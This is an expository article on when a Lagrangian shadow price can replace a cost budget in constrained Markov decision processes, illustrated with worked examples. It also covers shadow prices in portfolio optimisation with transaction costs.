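# When a Safety Constraint in Reinforcement Learning Can Be Replaced by a Shadow Price

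## The constrained problem, the priced problem and three tests for a shadow price

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, according to rules the designer sets. Many tasks also have a cost, a quantity the designer wants to keep low, such as the number of collisions, energy use or unsafe outputs. The designer can set a budget, which is an upper limit on the expected cost, and look for the most rewarding behaviour within that limit. Alternatively, the designer can put a price on the cost, subtract price times cost from the reward, and let the agent maximise the difference.

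Pricing is more convenient because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply unchanged. Whether it leads to the same behaviour as the budget depends on whether a suitable price exists and which other policies are optimal at that price. Economists call such a price a shadow price, meaning the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, derived from the optimisation problem rather than from a market. Mathematical finance uses the same term for a related object, a price process without transaction costs that can sometimes replace a market that has them.

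The difference matters most when the limit is not negotiable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between performance and the constraint, not the level that the trained model reaches. In their example, a language model that must produce no unsafe responses produces a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Finding a good coefficient is also laborious. In a task that required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, a bisection search needed seven full training runs. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for soft preferences.

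*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models that work from images and language, argues that a fixed penalty can still favour high-reward behaviour that breaks the cost budget. It instead sets an explicit budget and enforces it with a price that rises whenever the average cost is too high. The method still relies on a price, so we need to know exactly what a price can achieve.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

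The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; it is stationary if it depends only on the current state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The expected discounted reward of a policy is

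R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E denotes the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget b. The expected discounted cost C(π) has the same form as R(π), with c in place of r. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b.

P(b) is the constrained optimum, the best reward that the budget b allows. If there are several costs, each has its own budget. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Many authors write the constraint as a lower limit on a second reward, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

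The budget limits an average, so a policy can respect it even if some individual runs go well over. In this definition, "all policies" includes policies that use the whole history of the run and choose actions at random, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains. A designer who permits only some of these policies has a different problem, which may have a different answer.

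### The priced problem and its upper bound

The priced problem, also known as the Lagrangian relaxation, is to maximise R(π) − λC(π) without a constraint, where λ ≥ 0 is a fixed price per unit of cost. Because expectation is linear, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with the single reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a).

To compare its value with the constrained optimum, one has to add back the price of the whole budget. This gives the dual function:

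d(λ) = max over π of [ R(π) − λC(π) ] + λb.

The term λb is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on which policy is best. It does make d(λ) an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If C(π) ≤ b, then R(π) ≤ R(π) + λ(b − C(π)), because λ(b − C(π)) is not negative.
2. R(π) + λ(b − C(π)) ≤ d(λ), because d(λ) is the maximum of the left-hand side over all policies.

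Hence, at any price λ, no policy within the budget earns more than d(λ), so P(b) ≤ d(λ). This result is called weak duality. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the same argument for minimisation problems and note that it holds whether or not the problem is convex. Solving the priced problem exactly at a single price, even a badly chosen one, therefore gives an upper bound on P(b).

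The dual value D is the lowest upper bound that any price gives, which is the infimum of d(λ) over all λ ≥ 0. The duality gap is D − P(b), which is never negative by weak duality.

For each fixed policy, R(π) + λ(b − C(π)) is a straight line in λ, and d is the upper envelope of these lines, so d is convex and the search for the lowest bound has no false minima. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the constrained problem is non-convex and, in their setting of continuous states and actions, infinite-dimensional, while the search over prices is convex and has one unknown per constraint. The search still takes a lot of computation, because evaluating d at even one price means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

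### A one-step example

Suppose the agent acts once. A risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. A policy is the probability p of taking the risky action. Its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within the budget has p = 0.3 and an expected reward of 5.8.

In the priced problem the risky action is worth 10 − λ and the safe action is worth 4. The dual function is therefore

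d(λ) = max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.3λ.

The risky action is better when the price λ is below 6, so d(λ) = 10 − 0.7λ, which falls as λ rises. The safe action is better when λ is above 6, so d(λ) = 4 + 0.3λ, which rises with λ.

| Price λ | Best action in the priced problem | Its expected cost | Upper bound d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | risky | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | risky | 1 | 7.9 |
| 6 | risky or safe | 1 or 0 | 5.8 |
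| 9 | safe | 0 | 6.7 |
| 12 | safe | 0 | 7.6 |

The minimum is 5.8, at a price of 6. It equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

### The price as a slope

The shadow price of 6 is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. An extra 0.01 of budget lets the agent take the risky action with probability 0.31 instead of 0.30, and each switch from safe to risky gains 6 units of reward, so the optimum rises by 0.06. A firm does the same calculation when it works out what one more tonne of a raw material would be worth.

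The curve of best reward against budget, P(b), makes this general. It never falls, because a larger budget only adds options. Suppose the duality gap at budget b is zero and the price λ reaches the dual value there, so that d(λ) = P(b). Changing the budget to b′ changes the dual function at that same price by exactly λ(b′ − b), and weak duality holds at the new budget too. Therefore

P(b′) ≤ P(b) + λ(b′ − b) for every b′.

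Geometrically, a line of slope λ touches the curve at b and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the curve has a well-defined slope at b, that slope must be λ. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive this local result from the global one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the inequality to bound the reward gained by loosening a constraint, which is at most the price at the tighter setting times the change in the threshold.

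Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, checks the slope numerically on a small problem about when to replace an engine. The cost counts replacements, and the budget allows them in 0.2 of the discounted steps. The best deterministic policy within the budget never replaces the engine and earns 3.4545. With randomising allowed, the best policy within the budget replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.4074, uses the whole budget and earns 4.6727. The computed shadow price is 6.0909, and small changes to the budget in either direction give the same slope. Never replacing the engine uses none of the budget, so the average gain per unit of budget between 0 and 0.2 is (4.6727 − 3.4545)/0.2, which is also about 6.09. The curve is a straight line between these two budgets, as in the one-step example.

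In a second problem from Rawat's survey, a factory maximises profit under a carbon budget of 31.35 discounted tons, 30 per cent of what it would emit without a limit. The constrained optimum is 186.4 and the price is 1.20 per ton. The inequality implies that raising the budget to the unlimited level of about 104.5 tons can add at most 1.20 × 73.15, for a total of about 274. The true unconstrained optimum is 273.0, so the price at one budget gives a close bound for a budget more than three times as large. The bound is not always this close, because the curve can bend well below the line, but the curve never rises above it.

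The same interpretation applies to AI agents with computing budgets. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph under limits on graph edges, latency and tokens. Under standard regularity conditions, the shadow price of tokens is the accuracy gained per additional token.

A range of prices fits a single budget where the curve has a kink. With a budget of exactly 1 in the one-step example, the agent can take the risky action every time, so a larger budget gains nothing, and every price from 0 to 6 gives the same bound of 10. Where the curve is straight, one price fits a range of budgets. For example, a price of 6 is correct for a budget of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, so a designer who knows only the price cannot tell which of these budgets it is supposed to enforce. This is the simplest form of Ramirez and colleagues' complaint about trade-offs and levels.

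### Three tests

Whether a price can replace a budget breaks down into three tests, and a problem can pass one and fail the next.

The value test is whether the duality gap is zero. If it is not, every price gives a value higher than the budget allows, and no solution of a priced problem can both solve the constrained problem and use up the budget. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from outside reinforcement learning. Rewritten as a maximisation with the limit set at 0.6, the problem is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that maximises −cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6. The constrained optimum is −0.8. Any price below 1 makes 90 degrees the best choice, which breaks the limit, and any price above 1 makes 0 degrees the best choice, which leaves the limit unused. The dual value is −0.4, at a price of 1, so the gap is 0.4 and no price leads to the optimal angle.

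The attainment test is whether some finite price attains the dual value. Because D is an infimum, the bound may keep improving as the price grows, approaching D without equalling it. The usual safeguard is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with a margin. With one constraint, this means that C(π̄) ≤ b − ξ for some policy π̄ and some margin ξ > 0. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that for convex problems, the condition guarantees both a zero gap and a price that attains the dual value. CMDPs are not convex in the policy, but Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero under Slater's condition when rewards are bounded. Their proof uses occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair.

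Slater's condition also limits how high the price can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that any optimal price satisfies

λ ≤ (P(b) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

This is because the policy with slack is always available in the priced problem, so d(λ) is at least R(π̄) + λξ. That lower bound rises with the price, and once it passes P(b), no higher price can be optimal. In the one-step example, the safe action has reward 4 and leaves the whole budget of 0.3 unused, so the bound on the price is (5.8 − 4)/0.3 = 6, which equals the optimal price. Ding and colleagues regard the condition as mild because designers usually know of some policy that satisfies the constraint with slack. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the budget in the example were 0, no policy would have slack, yet a price of 6 would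 still reach the dual value of 4.

A shadow price passes the selection test if every optimum of the priced problem solves the constrained problem. Designers need this in practice because a training algorithm that solves the priced problem may return any of its optima. A zero gap does not guarantee it, because a zero gap means only that the dual value equals the optimal value of the constrained problem and does not identify which policies achieve that value.

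If the gap is zero and λ attains the dual value, every policy that solves the constrained problem is also optimal in the priced problem. To see this, let π solve the constrained problem. Then R(π) = d(λ), so both inequalities in the proof of weak duality must be equalities. Therefore π is optimal in the priced problem and λ(b − C(π)) = 0, which means that either the policy uses the budget exactly or the price is zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states this result and points out that its converse fails, since the priced problem can have other optima that do not solve the constrained one. Its four authors had proved the zero gap two years earlier, and had written then that it made the constrained and priced problems equivalent.

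*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) still takes the stronger reading. It states that training with an adjustable price is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, given unlimited data, because CMDPs have a zero duality gap. That conclusion requires passing the selection test, or some way around it, as well as the value test. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls it "defective" to treat a CMDP as an ordinary decision process by fixing the price, even at its optimal level.

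The one-step example passes the value test, since both numbers are 5.8, and the attainment test, since a price of 6 is finite. At that price the risky action is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the safe action, so every mixture of the two is also worth 4. Every value of p from 0 to 1 is therefore optimal in the priced problem, but only p = 0.3 solves the constrained problem. Always taking the risky action, for example, is one of these optima but incurs more than three times the permitted cost.

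## Shadow prices in markets with transaction costs

Mathematical finance has studied a similar replacement since the 1990s. Investors pay slightly more to buy shares than they receive for selling them, which complicates the choice of when and how much to trade. Czichowsky, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer (2018) explain in *Transaction Costs, Shadow Prices, and Duality in Discrete Time* that these costs have no qualitatively new effect on behaviour if the same investor would trade the same way and do equally well in a cost-free market, where a single price applies to purchases and sales.

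In a CMDP, a shadow price is one number for each constraint, but in finance it is a price process, with a value for every date and every course of events. This makes it harder to prove that a shadow price exists, and in some simple markets none does.

### Bid, ask and the prices between them

A market has cash, whose value is always 1, and one stock. At date t a buyer pays the ask price S_t for a share and a seller receives the bid price (1 − k)S_t. The cost rate k is between 0 and 1, and the interval from bid to ask is the spread. An investor starts with x in cash, trades, converts everything back into cash at the final date T, and wants to maximise the expected utility E[U(g)] of the final amount g. The utility function U rises with wealth, but each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, so the investor dislikes risk.

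Most of the examples use logarithmic utility, which falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. An investor with this utility rejects any strategy that could ruin them. They must therefore be solvent at every date, meaning they would not be in debt after selling all their shares at the bid or buying back all the shares they owe at the ask.

Now choose a price S̃_t inside the spread at each date and let the investor trade at it without costs. They can copy any strategy from the original market, paying no more for each purchase and receiving no less for each sale. Writing u(x) for the best expected utility with costs and u(x; S̃) for the best without costs at the price S̃, we get

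u(x) ≤ u(x; S̃) for every price process S̃ inside the spread.

Every cost-free market with prices in the bid-ask spread gives an upper bound on what the investor can achieve with costs, which is the counterpart of weak duality. A shadow price is a price process S̃ in the spread for which some optimal cost-free strategy buys only when S̃ equals the ask and sells only when S̃ equals the bid. The investor can make the same trades in the original market for the same amounts of cash. Since no strategy with costs can beat the cost-free optimum, this strategy is optimal in both markets. The shadow price therefore defines the least favourable cost-free market in the spread.

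*On the Existence of Shadow Prices* (Benedetti, Campi and colleagues, 2012) uses a shorter definition, which requires only that the best expected utility is the same in both markets. The two definitions agree because U is strictly concave, which makes the optimal final wealth unique. If the cost-free price were better than the bid or ask at any moment when the investor trades, the same trades at that price would leave them with more cash and higher utility. A shadow price depends on the investor's utility function and starting wealth as well as on the market, so two investors in the same market may need different ones.

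A one-period market shows how this works. The ask is 100 today and the bid is 90, so k = 0.1. Tomorrow the ask is 150 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.3, which makes the bid 135 or 45. The investor has 100 in cash and logarithmic utility. A share bought today at 100 brings a gain of 35 or a loss of 55, and the best number of shares n maximises

0.7 log(100 + 35n) + 0.3 log(100 − 55n).

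The solution is n = 32/77, or about 0.416 shares. Because the investor buys today and sells tomorrow, the shadow price must be 100 today and 135 or 45 tomorrow. An investor who pays no transaction costs and faces those prices maximises the same expression, and so buys the same number of shares.

If the two outcomes were equally likely, the investor would not trade. A share bought at 100 would sell for 90 on average, and a share sold short (borrowed and sold) at 90 would cost 100 on average to buy back. One shadow price is then 95 today and 142.5 or 47.5 tomorrow. The stock has no expected gain at those prices, so a risk-averse investor would neither buy it nor sell it short. Prices of 96 today and 144 or 48 tomorrow also form a shadow price, so a shadow price need not be unique.

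### The price as a ratio of two dual variables

In duality theory, the shadow price is the ratio Y¹/Y⁰ of two dual variables. Y⁰ is the marginal utility of cash, the rate at which extra cash at a given date would raise the investor's expected utility. Y¹ is the marginal utility of shares. The ratio is therefore the amount of cash the investor would just be willing to exchange for a share.

At an optimum this ratio lies inside the spread. If it were below the bid, the investor would gain by selling more shares, and if it were above the ask, they would gain by buying more. It equals the ask when the investor is buying and the bid when they are selling. In the first version of the one-period market, with U = log, the marginal utility of final cash g is 1/g:

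| | Today | Tomorrow, price up | Tomorrow, price down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cash before buying or after selling | 100 | 114.55 | 77.14 |
| Marginal utility of cash, Y⁰ | 0.01000 | 0.00873 | 0.01296 |
| Marginal utility of shares, Y¹ | 1.000 | 1.179 | 0.583 |
| Ratio Y¹/Y⁰ | 100 | 135 | 45 |

Tomorrow's two values of Y⁰ average 0.01 and those of Y¹ average 1, which are also today's values. A process whose expected future value always equals its present value is a martingale, so both dual variables are martingales here. In larger markets, whether the ratio is a shadow price depends on this property.

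*On the Game Interpretation of a Shadow Price Process* (Rokhlin, 2011) derives the ratio from Lagrange multipliers. The investor has a cash account and a stock account, with a separate constraint on each at each date and in each state of the world. The multipliers on these constraints are Y⁰ and Y¹, and their ratio is the equilibrium exchange rate between stock and cash.

The dual variables also give a bound on utility. Take two positive martingales Z⁰ and Z¹ whose ratio stays inside the spread, with Z⁰ starting at 1. Such a pair is a consistent price system. For y > 0, let V(y) be the largest value of U(g) − yg over all g > 0. Then:

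1. U(g) ≤ V(yZ⁰_T) + yZ⁰_T g for any final wealth g, by the definition of V.
2. E[Z⁰_T g] ≤ x for any g that the investor can reach from x, because trading at the price Z¹/Z⁰ gives no expected gain once Z⁰ weights the outcomes.
3. Taking expectations, u(x) ≤ E[V(yZ⁰_T)] + xy.

The dual problem is to minimize the right-hand side. The second step also holds for cost-free trading at the price Z¹/Z⁰, so the right-hand side bounds the utility of a cost-free investor at that price too. In the one-period market, the inequality becomes an equality when y = 0.01 and Z⁰ = Y⁰/0.01.

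### Finite markets and the martingale condition

Kallsen and Muhle-Karbe (2009) prove in *Existence of Shadow Prices in Finite Probability Spaces* that a shadow price exists when there are finitely many dates and possible outcomes. They assume only that an optimal strategy exists and that its expected utility is not minus infinity. Prices may jump by any amount from one date to the next.

Their proof treats purchases and sales as separate variables, each constrained to be nonnegative. This makes the investor's problem a finite-dimensional convex problem with linear constraints, for which standard theorems guarantee Lagrange multipliers. The multiplier on the purchase constraint sets a discount from the ask, and the multiplier on the sale constraint sets a premium over the bid. The optimality conditions make the discounted ask equal to the increased bid, so the two multipliers define a single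 price. A multiplier is zero whenever its constraint has slack, so the discount is zero when the investor buys and the premium is zero when they sell.

Rokhlin reaches the same result by a continuity argument. If a strategy leaves the investor with positive wealth in each of finitely many outcomes, a small enough change in prices leaves wealth positive in all of them. With infinitely many outcomes, wealth can be positive everywhere and still come arbitrarily close to zero, so a tiny change in prices can make it negative in some outcome.

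Cvitanić and Karatzas proved the classical result for infinite markets in 1996, for prices driven by continuous random noise. If the dual problem has a minimiser that is a martingale, the ratio Y¹/Y⁰ is a shadow price. This follows from the bound above. When Y⁰ and Y¹ are martingales, the bound also applies to investors who trade without costs at the price Y¹/Y⁰. The minimiser makes the bound equal to u(x), so those investors cannot do better than the investor who pays costs.

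*Shadow prices for continuous processes* (Czichowsky, Schachermayer and Yang, 2018) quotes the original authors' comment on the martingale condition, "This assumption is a big one!" Cvitanić and Wang later proved that a minimiser exists, but only among supermartingales, which may fall but not rise on average. If Y⁰ falls on average, the bound still covers every strategy that is solvent with transaction costs. It may not cover an investor who trades at S̃ without costs, because that investor can be solvent at S̃ while holding a position that would be insolvent at the bid and ask prices.

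In discrete time, Czichowsky, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer prove the converse result that any shadow price must be the ratio from some dual minimiser. This makes failures easy to check, because if the minimiser is unique and its ratio is not a shadow price, then no shadow price exists.

### Optimal trades that force an arbitrage

Benedetti and colleagues describe a market with three dates and no shadow price. The bid always falls from 3 to 2 to 1. The ask also starts at 3. At date 1 it is usually 2, but it is 2 + j with probability 2^(−n−j) for each j = 1, 2, 3, …, where n is a large fixed number. If the ask is 2 + j at date 1 (including j = 0), then at date 2 it rises to 3 + j with probability 2^(−n−j) and otherwise falls to 1. The investor has logarithmic utility and starts with 4 in cash and a debt of one share, so their initial wealth is 1.

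The optimal strategy follows in three steps:

1. At date 0 the investor buys back the share they owe, at 3, and holds no stock. Owning stock would lose money on average. Owing stock is impossible, however small the amount, because the ask at date 1 has no upper limit and buying back could cost more than the investor has.
2. At date 1 they sell short at the bid of 2. The loss from selling short is now limited in each state, since the ask can rise only to 3 + j, and it will almost certainly be 1.
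3. At date 2 they buy the shares back at the ask.

A shadow price must equal the price of each of these trades, so it must be 3 at date 0 and 2 at date 1. An investor who pays no transaction costs could then sell short at 3 and buy back at 2, making a certain profit of 1 per share on any number of shares. This arbitrage makes the best expected utility infinite, which rules out the only candidate, so there is no shadow price.

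The arbitrage disappears if short selling is banned. An investor who starts with only cash then does best by not trading, because the stock loses value on average. Any price process within the spread that never rises on average is a shadow price. This includes the one that falls from 3 to 2 to 1, since the investor cannot profit from the fall.

This is a case of a general theorem. Loewenstein had shown that a shadow price exists for continuous bid and ask prices when investors cannot sell short, assuming that an optimal strategy exists. Benedetti and colleagues prove that an optimal strategy exists and extend the result to many assets and to prices that jump. They assume that the best expected utility is finite, that U satisfies a mild growth condition, and that a suitable supermartingale version of a consistent price system lies strictly inside the spread. The ban on short selling covers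 every asset, including cash, so the investor cannot borrow money either.

The ban works because it keeps the investor's holdings of cash and stock non-negative. If Y⁰ and Y¹ never rise on average, the value of such holdings, measured with Y⁰ and Y¹, cannot rise on average either. This is true with or without transaction costs, so the utility bound covers both markets even when the dual variables are not martingales. The argument fails for an investor who owes shares, because that investor gains when Y¹ falls.

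The proof builds the dual variables from the optimal strategy. It adds a small amount of an asset to the investor's holdings at date t, measures the increase in the best attainable expected utility, and divides by the amount added. Because the investor could exchange the extra holding for another asset at the quoted prices, the ratios of these marginal values lie inside the spread.

### A solvency limit that is tighter with costs

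The market in the previous example has unbounded prices and an unbounded spread, and its only candidate for a shadow price allows arbitrage. Czichowsky, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer show that a shadow price can fail to exist without any of these features. Their market has bounded prices and a constant cost rate k, and the candidate price allows no arbitrage.

The investor again has logarithmic utility and starts with 1 in cash. The ask price is 2 at date 0. At date 1 it is 3 with probability 1 − ε, and 1 + 1/n with probability ε2⁻ⁿ for each n = 1, 2, 3, … The stock is attractive because ε is small, but its price can fall arbitrarily close to 1.

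Suppose the investor buys q shares at date 0. Their cash is then 1 − 2q, which may be negative because they can borrow. To be solvent at date 1 they need

1 − 2q + q(1 − k)S₁ ≥ 0 for every possible value of S₁.

As S₁ approaches 1, the condition becomes 1 − q(1 + k) ≥ 0, so q can be at most 1/(1 + k). When ε is below one third, the investor buys this maximum. At date 1 the probabilities are again favourable enough that they buy a little more in every state, and at date 2 they sell everything. A shadow price would therefore have to equal the ask at dates 0 and 1 and the bid at date 2.

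An investor who trades at the candidate price without transaction costs values the shares at S₁ instead of (1 − k)S₁. They must satisfy 1 + q(S₁ − 2) ≥ 0, which allows any purchase up to q = 1. They buy one share and get higher expected utility, so the candidate fails and no shadow price exists.

With k = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.990 shares with costs and 1 share without. From date 1 onwards, both investors have the same opportunities in proportion to their wealth, so the difference in expected utility comes entirely from the first purchase. This difference, which measures the size of the failure, is about 0.0035, equivalent to 0.35 per cent more wealth.

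The dual variables show the same problem. The marginal utility of cash, Y⁰, is 1 today, but its expected value at date 1 is only about 0.65, so it is far from a martingale. Extra cash is worth more today because it lets the investor buy more shares while remaining solvent.

This investor never sells stock short but does borrow, since 0.990 shares cost 1.98 and they have only 1 in cash. Because of this borrowing, the theorem of Benedetti and colleagues does not apply. A longer version of the calculation shows that, with the ask prices held fixed, no shadow price exists at any lower cost rate either.

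An approximate shadow price can still help find good strategies. *Almost Perfect Shadow Prices* (Mayerhofer, 2024) considers investors who maximise long-term returns for a given average volatility. A simple guess at the shadow price yields a strategy that is asymptotically optimal at third order for small spreads. Transaction costs have a second-order effect, so the strategy is essentially optimal. Other strategies do better at fourth order unless the investor's risk aversion is one. For a risk-neutral investor, no shadow price exists.

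### Continuous prices

Both failures involve a solvency limit that binds before the final date. When the stock price moves continuously, a market condition called "no unbounded profit with bounded risk" can rule this out. Under this condition, traders who risk at most one unit of wealth and pay no transaction costs cannot make arbitrarily large gains with some fixed positive probability.

Czichowsky, Schachermayer and Yang prove that a shadow price exists if the stock price is continuous and meets this condition, provided that the best expected utility is finite and U satisfies the usual growth condition. The proof has two parts:

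1. The condition supplies a positive process that, when multiplied by the investor's liquidation value, gives a process that cannot rise on average. A non-negative process of this kind stays at zero once it reaches zero. The optimal final wealth is positive, so the liquidation value must be positive at every earlier date.
2. Any downward drift in Y⁰, multiplied by the liquidation value, would create a downward drift in the value of the optimal portfolio as measured by the dual variables. That value is a martingale and has no drift. Since the liquidation value is positive, Y⁰ has no drift either, and the same then follows for Y¹.

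The dual minimiser is therefore a local martingale, the slightly weaker property that the result of Cvitanić and Karatzas needs in continuous time.

The condition cannot be replaced with the natural alternative that takes costs into account, namely that a consistent price system exists at every positive cost rate. The three authors had hoped to prove that it could, but found a counterexample. In it, the stock price starts at 1, grows as eᵗ until a randomly moving signal reaches zero, and then stays constant. The investor can watch the signal, which moves continuously and drifts downwards.

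Without costs, the investor could borrow without limit to buy a stock that never falls. With costs, a round trip loses a fraction k of the purchase, so an investor with wealth 1 can buy at most 1/k shares at the start. At a cost rate of 1 per cent, they can borrow 99 and buy 100 shares, which they could sell for the 99 they owe. Their best expected utility is finite. When the signal is high enough, growth will almost certainly continue for some time, and the optimal strategy is to hold the maximum and keep buying as the price rises. The candidate shadow price must then equal the ask, which only rises, so an investor trading at that price without costs has infinite expected utility.

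The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a variant of the example, the stock's growth stops without warning at a random time, with a constant probability rate α per unit of time. The cost-free price equals the ask while the stock grows and drops by a fraction k to the bid when growth stops. An investor trading at this price without costs therefore faces the same loss that the costs would cause. With k = 0.01 and α = 20, the best holding in either market is 80 times the investor's wealth, below the limit of 100. A shadow price exists even though the stock still allows unbounded profit with bounded risk, and it jumps even though the stock price is continuous.

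### Bounds that no price attains

In the terms used for CMDPs, the failures described so far pass the value test but fail the attainment test, because the values of cost-free markets get arbitrarily close to the value with costs but never equal it.

The arbitrage example shows this. We can modify the failed candidate, which is 3, then 2, then the ask, by raising its date 1 price to 103 only in the state where the ask is 103. An investor who sells q shares short at date 0 now loses 100q in that state, so q must be below 0.01. In every other state the short sale gains less than 0.01, so it adds less than 0.01 to expected logarithmic utility. The investor can also profit from the high price after it occurs, but the state is so unlikely that this adds almost nothing. If we instead change the price in a state with a high enough ask, the investor's advantage becomes as small as we like. The lowest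 upper bound therefore equals the value with costs, but no price process attains it.

The duality theorem of Czichowsky, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer implies the same for their example. It states that the optimal dual value is the infimum over consistent price systems and equals u(x), the best utility with costs. Each consistent price system also bounds the utility of an investor who trades at its price without costs, so the best utilities of such investors come arbitrarily close to u(x). The corresponding continuous-time theorem covers the ever-rising stock.

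Rokhlin gives an example with a true gap, but it needs an unusual objective. The stock costs 4 to buy today, sells for 1 today, and will be worth either 1 or 4 tomorrow, so no trade can make a profit. The possible outcomes form an infinite sequence in which the values 1 and 4 alternate. The objective is the sum of two terms, the second of which is absent when an investor maximises expected utility. The first is the ordinary expectation of final wealth, which gives the value 1 twice the weight of the value 4, so the fair price today is 2. The second is a Banach limit, a generalised limit that ignores any finite number of outcomes. Here it weights the two values equally, so the fair price is 2.5. Any cost-free price other than 2 allows unlimited expected gains on some finite set of outcomes, and a price of 2 allows unlimited gains in the Banach limit. Every cost-free market therefore has infinite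 value, while the market with costs has finite value.

Rokhlin also proposes a weaker kind of shadow price that exists under mild conditions. He treats the problem as a game in which the trader chooses a strategy and the market chooses a price in the spread. He then replaces each strategy's utility at a price S with a relaxed utility, which is the lowest utility the strategy can have at prices arbitrarily close to S, in a suitable sense. S is a generalised shadow price if the best relaxed utility at S equals the best utility with transaction costs.

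The failed candidate in the arbitrage example is a generalised shadow price. Some prices arbitrarily close to it match the high ask in a remote state, where a short position held from date 0 leads to ruin. That position therefore has a relaxed utility of minus infinity, which rules out the arbitrage.

Czichowsky, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer keep the original utility and weaken the comparison instead. Suppose the investor has followed the optimal strategy up to date t and may now make one extra trade without costs at the price Y¹_t/Y⁰_t, while all their other trades still incur costs. They have no reason to make the extra trade, because buying ν shares adds at most νY¹_t to expected utility and paying for them subtracts ν(Y¹_t/Y⁰_t)Y⁰_t, which is the same amount. Every dual minimiser therefore gives a "local" shadow price.

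The local property does not extend to free trading at all dates. In the solvency example, an investor who bought more than 1/(1 + k) shares at date 0 would risk ruin by having to sell later at the bid price. An investor who faces no transaction costs can avoid this risk by selling at the candidate price at date 1.

### Trading just before a jump

A shadow price can exist even when the stock price jumps. Finite markets and the theorem for markets without short selling both allow jumps. In continuous time, however, jumps create a further difficulty, because an investor may trade just before a jump, at the jump and just after it, and a single price process may not match all these trades.

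Czichowsky and Schachermayer (2014), in *Duality Theory for Portfolio Optimisation under Transaction Costs*, illustrate this with a jump at a time known in advance, such as a scheduled speech by the head of the European Central Bank at time 1/2. In one example, the investor buys steadily before the speech, sells at once if the news is bad, and then resumes buying. A shadow price must equal the ask before the speech, the bid at time 1/2 and the ask again immediately afterwards, so it has to jump both when it reaches time 1/2 and just after. Standard price processes are right-continuous, which rules out the second jump, so none of them can be a shadow price here.

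In a second example, no shadow price exists, even among processes that may jump on both sides. With positive probability, the investor sells at every time before 1/2 and at every time from 1/2 onwards, but buys "immediately before" 1/2. In the model, this purchase takes place at the left limit, the value that the stock price approaches as time approaches 1/2 from below. A shadow price would have to equal the bid at every time before 1/2 and yet approach the ask as time approaches 1/2, which no process can do.

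The solution is a pair of processes, (Ŝᵖ, Ŝ). The process Ŝᵖ prices trades made immediately before a predictable time, such as the speech, and Ŝ prices all other trades. Ŝ lies between the current bid and ask, and Ŝᵖ lies between the bid and ask just before the jump. The optimal strategy buys only when the process that prices the trade equals the ask and sells only when it equals the bid.

Both processes come from the dual problem. Take a sequence of consistent price systems whose bounds approach the dual value. After suitable averaging, their values at each time converge to the dual variables behind Ŝ, and their left limits converge to the dual variables behind Ŝᵖ. The two can disagree because the limit of the left limits need not equal the left limit of the limits. If X is one of the dual variables behind Ŝ and Xᵖ is its partner behind Ŝᵖ, then at any predictable time τ

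X_(τ−) ≥ Xᵖ_τ ≥ E[X_τ | information just before τ],

where X_(τ−) is the left limit of X at τ. Xᵖ lies between these two values, which is why the authors call the pair a "sandwiched" shadow price.

They prove that a sandwiched shadow price exists for general price processes with jumps, assuming that consistent price systems exist locally at every lower cost rate, U satisfies the growth condition, and the best expected utility is finite. The dual value is again an infimum over local consistent price systems, with no duality gap.

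The theorem compares the optimal strategy with costs only to strategies that trade without costs at the sandwiched price but remain solvent at the original bid and ask. None of these strategies achieves a higher expected utility. The solvency restriction is essential even when prices are continuous. In the example of the ever-rising stock, the candidate price meets this weaker standard because an investor who must remain solvent at the original bid and ask cannot borrow without limit. An investor who trades without costs and needs to be solvent only at the candidate price can still do better.

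*Optimal Investment with Random Endowments and Transaction Costs* (2015) extends the sandwiched construction to investors who also receive a random endowment, under an additional technical assumption.

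## Standard constrained decision problems, where the duality gap is zero

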